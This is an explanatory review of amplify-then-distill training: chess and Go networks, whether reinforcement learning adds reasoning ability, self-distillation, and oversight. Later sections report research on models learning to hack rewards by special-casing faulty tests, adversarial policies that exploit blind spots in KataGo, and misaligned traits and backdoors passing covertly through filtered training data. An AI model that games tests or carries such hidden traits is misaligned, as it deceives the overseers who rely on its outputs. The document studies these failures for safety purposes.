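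Look-ahead can work properly without determining the network's final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same Leela network with a logit lens, which feeds the internal values after each layer straight to the output stage to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but no longer did in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them.

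The look-ahead seemed intact. Patching the third move's square still had an outsized effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the winner rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network played.

The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, usually as part of a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they changed the internal values after a late layer so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

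This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, though the change also had other effects. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in which no layer of the original had found the answer, so the change does more than recover solutions that earlier layers found and later layers dropped.

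Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target was not at fault. Such positions are rare in training games, where cautious moves usually work, and the network favored cautious moves in the puzzles too, where they were wrong.

### How to tell computation from a shortcut

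A network seems most likely to keep carrying out the steps when it has enough capacity, training leads it to them, and no simpler rule gives the same answers. GPT-2 Small apparently lacked the capacity for 11-digit numbers. Capacity alone is not enough, because two-layer networks of the same design learned to multiply only when trained with traces or the extra penalty. There is also no obvious simpler rule for finding the middle digits of a long product.

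A network learns a shortcut instead of the full computation when a simple rule is right most of the time, as caution is in chess. The puzzles whose traces stopped mattering under outcome rewards probably had such shortcuts. A partial score can hide the difference between a shortcut and the full computation. The two-layer network trained only on answers got about 81% of individual digits right, even though almost all its products were wrong.

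Testing a network on new examples of the same kind can rule out memorisation, but a network that uses a good shortcut will also pass. A more useful test uses inputs on which the steps and the likely shortcut give different answers, such as chess positions where the winning move is a sacrifice. For multiplication, an obvious test is to use longer numbers than those in training, because the written procedure works for any length. Deng and colleagues trained and tested each network on numbers of one fixed length, so their results don't show whether the networks can multiply longer ones.

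The most direct test is to change an intermediate value inside the network. Suppose a network multiplies 12 by 34 using the running totals 8, 10 and 4. If we changed the 10 to 20, the tens digit would still be 0, but the carry would rise from 1 to 2 and the answer should become 508. We would not expect 508 from a network that had memorised 408. If the predicted change appeared across many problems, it would be strong evidence that the network calculates by columns.

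Even when a network does carry out the steps internally, the calculation may be only one influence on its answer. In one forgotten puzzle, a mate in two, Leela's network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the connection that carries information back from the third move, this fell to 1.0%. The look-ahead affected the output, but the network gave a different move a higher probability in both cases.

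## Does the loop create new competence or bring out what pretraining stored?

Anthony and colleagues' Hex network gained all its skill from the loop, whereas a language model enters the loop already pretrained. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference limits what the loop can add. Hex offers at most 81 moves, and the search tries each at least once. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, each chosen from tens of thousands, so a language model with random weights would almost never write a correct trace to learn from. Pretraining solves this by concentrating the model's attempts on sensible text. It also narrows the attempts, because one that is far from familiar text is usually nonsense and fails the check.

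Suppose a model tries each question 16 times, as DeepSeek's did. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct trace, at least one succeeds 81% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, at least one succeeds only 0.16% of the time, and training will probably never reinforce a correct trace for that question. Liu and colleagues assume in their theory of the loop that the model has some chance of solving every question. But the model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on easier questions can make it more likely to write a correct trace for a question it has never solved. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

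### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k stays flat

Most of the evidence uses pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a test is the average over its problems. With one attempt, it measures reliability. With hundreds, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and training changes the model's chances like this:

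| Number of problems | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

Pass@1 rises from 5.2% to 35.2%, but pass@256 stays at 59.9%. The model was already almost certain to solve each of the 50 problems at least once in 256 attempts, so solving them seven times as often does not raise pass@256.

Now suppose that training also lowers the chance on the ten harder problems from 0.02 to 0.001. Pass@1 barely changes, at 35.0%, but pass@256 falls to 52.3%, so the original model does better when both get 256 attempts. Even if training raised the chance on five of the 40 unsolved problems to 0.02, pass@256 would reach only 57.2%, still below the original model's score. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model gains the ability to solve new problems.

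### The case that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B as it trains on 2,000 competition problems, with scores in per cent:

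| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had missed, but failed on four that the original had solved.

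A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems in GSM8K, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model had written at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

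*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test on 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. When the researchers sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. On these problems, training made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already sometimes find.

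Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above the original at every number of attempts they tested. The student gained new abilities from its teacher, but this leaves open where R1's own ability came from.

### Longer training and newer tests

*ProRL*, which reports a much longer reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-weight model, argues in response that the pattern appears mainly in subjects where the original model is already well trained, and that training can add a great deal in other subjects. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its released models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version and its starting model solved the same 2,388 of 3,404 questions. The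 trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to its 40% with 1,024. The trained model stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested, so the reply was partly right. ProRL's starting model was a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so much of what ProRL brought out had come from those traces as well as from pretraining.

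*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues against drawing conclusions from the total. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on that problem can't raise the score. But it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which makes it less likely to solve other problems. On two hard math tests, training a Qwen model from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

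They also tracked the problems that the original model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on both hard tests. Because there are no correct traces to copy, this training works by making the failed attempts less likely, which shifts probability to traces the model would otherwise have tried less often.

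This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but the extension is small. Chen and colleagues built a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On three of four tests, its pass@256 was within half a point of the original model's, so it mainly prevented losses. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Some of the newly solved problems were already within the original model's reach, because a model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time. For the same reason, a problem can look lost after training when the model can still solve it.

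Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to isolate the effect of pretraining. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. The range of images it could classify correctly within several attempts shrank, but this did not happen when the same reinforcement learning began from random weights. Digit recognition is very different from written reasoning, but the experiment varies whether the network is pretrained, which always differs between a game player and a language model.

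Their results with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model help reconcile the two sides. On a set of Olympiad problems, training on hard problems raised pass@128 from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. With longer training on hard problems, the model kept solving more problems it had never solved before, but it forgot easier ones, and the total number it could solve fell. A model that starts out poor at a subject has little to forget, so forgetting doesn't hide its gains, but in mathematics, where the model starts out strong, the losses can outweigh the gains.

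Other results also depend on the starting point:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a partly pretrained model. After the same model had been fine-tuned on solutions, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32.
- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7-billion-weight model lost its lead on AIME problems as attempts increased, whereas a 32-billion-weight model kept its lead throughout.
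- Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion weights and saw two phases. The set of problems it could solve grew at first, and then the model became more reliable within that set.

The claim in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities is therefore too strong. It rests on a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 in one model. But most of the gain in these experiments seems to come from models solving more reliably what they could already solve sometimes, and the new abilities are modest. Tang and colleagues describe the growth phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is closer to bringing out a stored ability than to creating one.

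The loop is better able to create new competence when amplification does more than sample. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that search and distillation can supply traces the student would not have written. For example, Polu and colleagues' theorem prover proved its deepest inequalities only after training on its own proofs of easier ones. A proof checker accepted those proofs, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

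Sharpening also matters a lot in practice because few users can sift through 2,048 attempts. A model that succeeds 96% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 12% of the time, even if both could eventually find every answer. For the overseer, the important point is that the model already had the ability before the check.

### What self-distillation transfers

Self-distillation seems able to take a model beyond its existing abilities, because the teacher gets help that the student does not. Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the student learns from that help. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that writes a long trace before the reply. With thinking off, the model replies immediately, though its reply can still include working.

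They reproduced a method called OPSD, a form of on-policy distillation. The student writes solutions with thinking off, and the teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the reference solution and has thinking on. The researchers then varied the two kinds of help separately. They removed the reference solution or swapped it for the solution to a different problem, and they turned the teacher's thinking off. The table gives the 8-billion-weight student's average accuracy on three competitions, with thinking off:

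| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher thinks | Teacher does not think |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| One for another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The original model scored 19.3%, so the entire gain depended on the thinking teacher. Showing the right solution worked no better than showing an irrelevant one, and showing no solution worked best. GRPO with thinking off reached 23.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions reached 50.0%.

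The student had mostly gone back to writing long reasoning. Its replies and those of the other Qwen students became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that normally ends a thinking block. The original model never produced this marker with thinking off. With thinking on, it already scored 63.1%, and OPSD raised that only to about 65%. Training had therefore brought back the model's existing long reasoning in a mode where the developers had switched it off.

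The result held for the larger models but was less clear for the smallest. The 1.7-billion-weight student scored 10.1% before training. After training, it scored 12.3% when its teacher saw no solution, 19.5% when the teacher saw the right one and 22.1% when the teacher saw one for another problem. Seeing a solution evidently helped this teacher, but the solution didn't have to be relevant. An Olmo model, which has no thinking switch, gained 3.6 points when taught by a copy of itself and 13.8 when taught by a separate thinking model in the same family.

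For programming, Adhinarta and colleagues examined SDPO, whose teacher sees a successful attempt and error messages from tests. Its developers had reported that it beat GRPO, but they had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the software tests. Adhinarta and colleagues held back half the problems instead. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on problems the models had not trained on:

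| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −9.9 | +2.6 |

On the problems it had trained on, the 8-billion-weight model gained 23.1 points with SDPO, and 18.4 points when scored on tests it hadn't seen. A program that passes the known tests is usually correct and passes the hidden ones too, so a model that has only memorised the solution does well on both. Hidden tests for familiar problems are therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems.

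SDPO also harmed other skills. After training on chemistry questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.7% on chemistry with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But its average score on three other sciences and a tool-use test fell by 16.6 points with SDPO, while it rose by 1.6 points with GRPO. Training with SDPO on biology, physics or materials science caused similar losses of 7 to 13 points, but training on tool use did not.

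The directions of the updates fit these results. On new mathematics problems, GRPO's update had a cosine similarity of +0.12 with the direction that would raise the 8-billion-weight model's reward, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. All six versions of OPSD had a similarity of about −0.16. Self-distillation gave a very steady signal, but it did not reinforce the model's own correct solutions.

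These experiments cover only two methods and two families of models. The results of He and colleagues' Self-Distillation Zero, which first trains the teacher to revise failed attempts, are harder to explain as only bringing out what pretraining stored. Revising its first attempt improved the Qwen model's accuracy by 1.1 points before this training and by 5.0 points after it. Self-distillation then taught the model to avoid many mistakes on its first attempt, and it used phrases like "let me start over" less often. Self-distillation without the revision training brought little improvement.

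The rise in pass@8 that He and colleagues cite is weak evidence that their method does more than sharpen, because ordinary reinforcement learning often raises pass@8 too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised pass@8 from 20.9% to 22.6% on the 2025 AIME while pass@256 fell. The improvement in revision is more interesting, but the model learned from revisions it had written itself, so it could already produce at least some good ones.

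### Separating origin, computation and visible steps

The terms composed and latent combine an ability's history with what an overseer can see of it. Distillation can change one without the other, so it's clearer to ask where an ability came from, how the model computes it now, and whether anyone can still obtain steps to check. The answers often differ:

| Case | Where the ability came from | How the model computes it now | Steps someone can check |
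|---|---|---|---|
| Hex network without search | The loop alone | Unknown, in one forward pass | None, though a new search can test the move |
| Two-layer multiplication network | Correct written traces | Apparently by columns, unlike the traces | None from the network |
| Qwen3 student with a thinking teacher | Its own thinking mode | With the help of long written reasoning | Yes |
| Self-Distillation Zero | Its own revisions that ended correctly | Partly without writing the revision | Yes, if asked to revise |
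| Puzzle model with causal importance near 0 | Pretraining and outcome rewards | Mostly before it writes the trace | Yes, but they don't explain the answer |

The Qwen3 student's ability was latent, in the sense that the model had it before the loop, yet a reader can follow its reasoning line by line. The multiplication network, whose ability was composed, learned only from correct steps but now shows no steps. The labels "latent" and "composed" would therefore give an overseer very little help in judging which of the two is easier to check.

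Steps that a model writes on request are useful even if they don't describe how it reached its first answer. Suppose a student immediately answers 408 to 12 × 34 and, when asked, writes out the three lines of long multiplication. If every line is right, the answer is right, however the student first got it. But the lines don't show how the student will answer the next question without them.

### One more latent skill, or a skill with a record?

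One view is that distillation turns composed steps into a latent skill like any other. The overseer saw the steps in the training data but hasn't seen what the network learned from them, and Bai and colleagues' network apparently learned something else. The loop then builds on whatever the network learned. Pretraining text also includes worked examples that textbook authors and editors checked, and nobody would call everything a model learned from those composed.

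The opposing view is that training on checked reasoning is still evidence for a model's answers after the model stops showing its steps. An overseer who knows that all the targets were correct can rule out that the student learned a wrong answer from them. When a textbook is in the pretraining data, nobody knows how much of the model's skill came from it and how much from unreliable text on the same subject. The loop keeps a record of its examples, so an overseer who discovers a faulty check can remove the traces it accepted and retrain the model.

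Both views are partly right. Distillation blurs the distinction between pretrained skills and skills learned from checked traces, because neither pretraining nor a checked trace determines how the network computes its answer. The skills still differ in origin, and how much that matters depends on how much of the skill the loop supplied. The record of checked examples covers everything taught to a network that starts from random weights and learns only from those examples, but it may cover only a small adjustment to a pretrained model.

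Nguyen and colleagues give some idea of how small the change is. They used a straight-line approximation around the original weights to predict the outputs of several models trained with reinforcement learning. The difference between the predicted and actual next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on other solutions. Reinforcement learning had left most of the original models' internal features in place. In such a model, the check determined which traces became more likely, but the ability to write them came largely from pretraining, where no overseer had checked it.

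## Does checking the steps control how the distilled model behaves?

An overseer may not need to know where a student's ability came from, as long as the student behaves as the checked process would. If a person would approve of everything the slow process does, and the student gives the same answers to every question it meets, then the student does no harm beyond what the slow process would have done, whatever happens inside the network. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network apparently used a different method from the one in its traces, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct products.

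Real students match the process imperfectly, but the argument has an approximate version. Let P(x) be how often question *x* comes up in training and Q(x) how often it comes up in use. If the student departs from the checked process on a share ε of questions drawn from P, then

share of departures in use ≤ C · ε, where C = max Q(x)/P(x)

If the questions in training and use come from the same source, C is 1, and a student that departs on 0.1% of questions in training departs on 0.1% in use. If no question is more than 20 times as common in use as in training, the student departs on at most 2% of questions in use.

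Each round of the loop is also a chance to correct the student's errors. In AlphaGo Zero, search leads the network into positions it overrates, and the results of those games correct its estimates. Search therefore improves both how well the system plays and how closely its play aims at winning. Distillation loses a little of both because the network only approximates the search, but the system still improves as long as search adds more than distillation loses. In iterated amplification, a person who splits questions could provide the same gains. On this view, distillation can introduce errors as long as the next round of amplification can correct them.

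This is a good argument, and it would probably be enough if the student only faced questions that training covered. It fails if the student faces other questions, if training passes on something that wasn't checked, or if errors grow faster than later rounds correct them.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of coverage because the rules score every finished game correctly. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by much the same loop as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

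The first adversary beat KataGo's network, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule against such passes and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

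Amateurs can beat the adversary, which wins against KataGo only by exploiting KataGo's mistakes. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

More search reduced KataGo's losses to this adversary, but it still lost most games. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 searches per move, far more than it needs to beat any human in normal play, it lost 97.3%. With 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. The search evaluates new positions with the same network, so a line that ends just before the capture still looks like a win.

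Later versions of KataGo trained on such positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions where a cyclic attack, as the researchers call it, was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. The table combines results from both teams, who kept retraining the adversary to find new variants of the attack:

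| Program under attack | Searches per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78 |

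In the nine-round defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 times per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 searches, so the defence made attacks harder. The attack variants look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy for one to stop.

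Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause of the weakness than network design. KataGo's original type of network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it bad at judging large rings, but the transformer works differently and had the same weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that deliberately targets rings, so such positions rarely arise and the loop has little to learn from.

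Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 searches. This mistake is only a few moves deep, so it is easier to catch with more search than a doomed ring is.

The weakness seems to have survived into 2026, although the evidence is thinner. Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, said in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", as 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said the method came from pitting weak programs against strong ones and can work even when the machine starts with a nine-stone advantage. KataGo's public training log shows that its self-play began moving to transformer networks in August 2026, but the earlier transformer result gives little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness. Work on particular blind spots continued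 through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page.

These results fit both the case for the loop and the case against it. Once positions with rings entered the training games, KataGo learned to handle the ones it saw, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. But the loop corrects errors only in the kinds of positions that training reaches, even when the game results are correct, as they were here. In terms of the bound above, an opponent who can steer the game chooses Q. If a kind of position makes up one in a million training positions and an adversary can reach it in most games, C is close to a million, so even a tiny ε gives no useful guarantee.

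An overseer who has checked the steps on many ordinary questions is in a similar position once a model is open to the public, because some users will look for questions nobody checked. A language model can receive a far wider range of inputs than a Go program can.

### Training on nothing but honest answers

Even on familiar questions, a student can learn something the check never tested. A model is said to hack its reward when it satisfies the test without doing the task. The obvious defence is to let no hacked answers into the training data, since models can pick up hacking from a small fraction of such examples, as Lu Wang (2026) found. The 2025 experiment *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* shows that this defence can fail:

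1. Give GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which is wrong. Tell it to pass the tests even if it must write special code for the wrong one.
2. Keep only the honest solutions.
3. Delete the instruction about passing the tests from the saved examples.
4. Fine-tune the same model on what remains.

With the instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem, used a language model to filter out hacks, and removed two or three more by hand, which left 146 examples. After training on these examples with the instruction removed, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in, the same training made the model hack less often.

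The cause seems to be in the traces. In half of those in the final training set, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. One task was to find the largest of three numbers, and a faulty test expected the first number instead. In the trace, the model planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the test, but the code it then wrote was correct.

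The filter checked only the answers, but distilling the traces also trains the model to reason the way they do. Because the instruction had been removed from the examples, the model learned to think about passing the tests without being asked. On new problems, this reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

Readers of the post objected that the filter might have missed some hacks, though 146 examples are few enough to check by hand, and the researchers saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Readers also objected that filtering might have removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving traces that discuss hacking where it makes little sense. The ten attempts per problem reduce this selection effect but don't rule it out. The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as training on hacked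 answers with it. A reader pointed out that this comparison is uneven, because a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

The effect also depends on the model. GPT-4o hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest examples without the instruction, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more after this training than after training on the same examples with the instruction included. The researchers do not think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today, and they tested only this one task.

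The experiment is a stronger argument against outcome checks than against step checks. A grader that looked for suspicious intentions could have removed many of these traces, but one that tested only whether each step was correct would have passed some of them, because "this test case is wrong" is a true statement. Nobody has published the most useful comparison, which would be to train the model on the same honest programs without their traces.

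### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader could see the talk of tests in those traces, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, the training data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. A teacher model is given a trait, such as a preference for cats, through instructions or fine-tuning. It then writes data unrelated to the trait, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to it. A student trained on the remaining data sometimes acquires the trait anyway.

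*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one version in which a student is trained on continuations of number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the original experiments also used code and written reasoning, and the traits included a tendency towards misalignment, meaning conduct that the model's developers and users wouldn't want.

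Skills can transfer the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and had it answer unrelated everyday instructions. A student, copied from the original model and trained on those answers, got better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than its teacher. A control student stayed at 26.6%. The paper also reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, can transfer.

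Checking the steps offers little protection here because it doesn't show why the teacher chose one correct step over another. A model can split 12 × 34 into 12 × 30 and 12 × 4, or into 10 × 34 and 2 × 34. Both are correct, so a proof checker would accept either. If a trait slightly changes how often the teacher picks each split, that pattern survives any filter for correctness. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the signal depends on such details rather than on meaning, since shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it.

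The first explanation of the effect relied on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Call these weights θ₀, and suppose that a small change Δ gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training questions respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

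η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the questions are about.

A model with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose the student starts as a copy of the original model, and the teacher's weights are higher by 0.1 and 0.2. On the training input (1, 1), the teacher's output is 0.3 higher, and gradient descent closes the gap by raising both student weights by 0.15. On the unseen input (0, 1), the teacher's output is 0.2 above the original model's, and the trained student's is 0.15 above it. But if the teacher's changes had been 0.3 and −0.1, training would have raised both student weights by 0.1. On (0, 1), the student's output would then have risen although the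 teacher's had fallen. A given trait may therefore fail to transfer, which fits researchers' finding that transfer varies widely from one animal to another.

The mechanism inside language models may be fairly simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal values. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote its data, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added it to a model without the special instructions, students trained on that model's data acquired the trait.

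The newest work disagrees about how much the teacher and student need to share. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different model family, Nemotron, did not improve at counting letters. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that the two networks must share starting weights, because otherwise they won't link the same traits to the same patterns. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that had only been pretrained and that differed in starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture, though sometimes in only one direction.

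*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives what is probably the safest summary, that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Using different base models lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect doesn't require LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, although LoRA may still affect how strong it is.

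Amplify-then-distill loops are unusually exposed to this because the teacher and student are normally versions of the same model. If one round's model has picked up an unwanted trait, training on its correct traces could help pass the trait to the next round's model. In most experiments so far, researchers deliberately give the teacher a trait and then look for it in the student. These experiments show that a loop could pass on unwanted traits, but not how often ordinary loops do.

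### Do errors grow from round to round?

In the permutation example, small errors in each distillation grew with depth until more training at the bottom reduced them. Critics of iterated amplification worry about errors that nobody notices. The person and the copies of the model can correct or outvote an error they recognise. But if they can't recognise it, every copy makes the same mistake, their combined answer contains it, and the next student learns it as correct. That student's copies then apply it to new kinds of question.

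A simple model shows when this leads to trouble. Suppose an answer depends on *q* subanswers, each wrong with a small probability eₙ. The team catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, any wrong subanswer it misses spoils the result, and distillation adds an error rate of *d*. Then, approximately,

eₙ₊₁ = q(1 − c)eₙ + d

| Subanswers, *q* | Share caught, *c* | Growth factor, q(1 − c) | Result with *d* = 1% |
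|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.8 | Levels off at 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 | About 26% after ten rounds |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | Levels off at 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | Past 20% in three rounds |

Errors level off only if *c*, the fraction of mistakes the team catches, is greater than 1 − 1/*q*, where *q* is the number of subanswers. The team has to catch more than half of the mistakes with two subanswers and more than 90% with ten. For mistakes nobody can recognise, *c* is 0, so those errors don't level off.

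The model overstates the effect of errors in that a wrong subanswer often doesn't spoil the whole answer. A comparison of two transit systems, for example, may reach the same conclusion even if one minor cost is slightly wrong. The model also understates the risk of error by treating mistakes as independent, when copies of the same AI model tend to make the same ones. The Go results suggest that *c* also varies greatly by type of error. KataGo's search corrects most ordinary misjudgements but, at normal settings, almost never prevents it from losing to the cyclic attack.

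Another objection is that the person, H, draws on memories and experience that aren't in the question, so the student, X, can't see them. Suppose H rejects a transit design because a similar line once flooded, but says only that the design is worse. X has to explain the decision from the information it has, and might infer that H dislikes long tunnels. Later rounds would then build on that rule. Christiano replies that this is a problem for machine learning in general. That is fair, but the loop makes it worse, because each round learns from the previous round's version of the rule and gets direct input from H on only a small share of the questions.

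The critics extend this argument to good conduct. Much of Christiano's work aims for a corrigible system, roughly one that tries to do what its operator wants and lets people correct it. Training data contain examples of corrigible behaviour but don't define the concept, so a student may learn a close imitation that works in familiar situations and fails in unfamiliar ones. If each new student imitates the last, the imitation could drift a little every round. Voting among copies would keep each round close to that round's slightly altered standard, which may no longer match the original.

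### Does good conduct survive an increase in power?

The worry about drift assumes that the first model behaved well for the right reasons. A model can also behave well because it is too weak to do harm, or because it hasn't yet generated the harmful options. For example, if a system started at one watt of power and used ten times as much after each improvement, nobody would notice a problem for several rounds. After ten rounds it would use 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. The flaw was there from the start and only became serious as the system grew.

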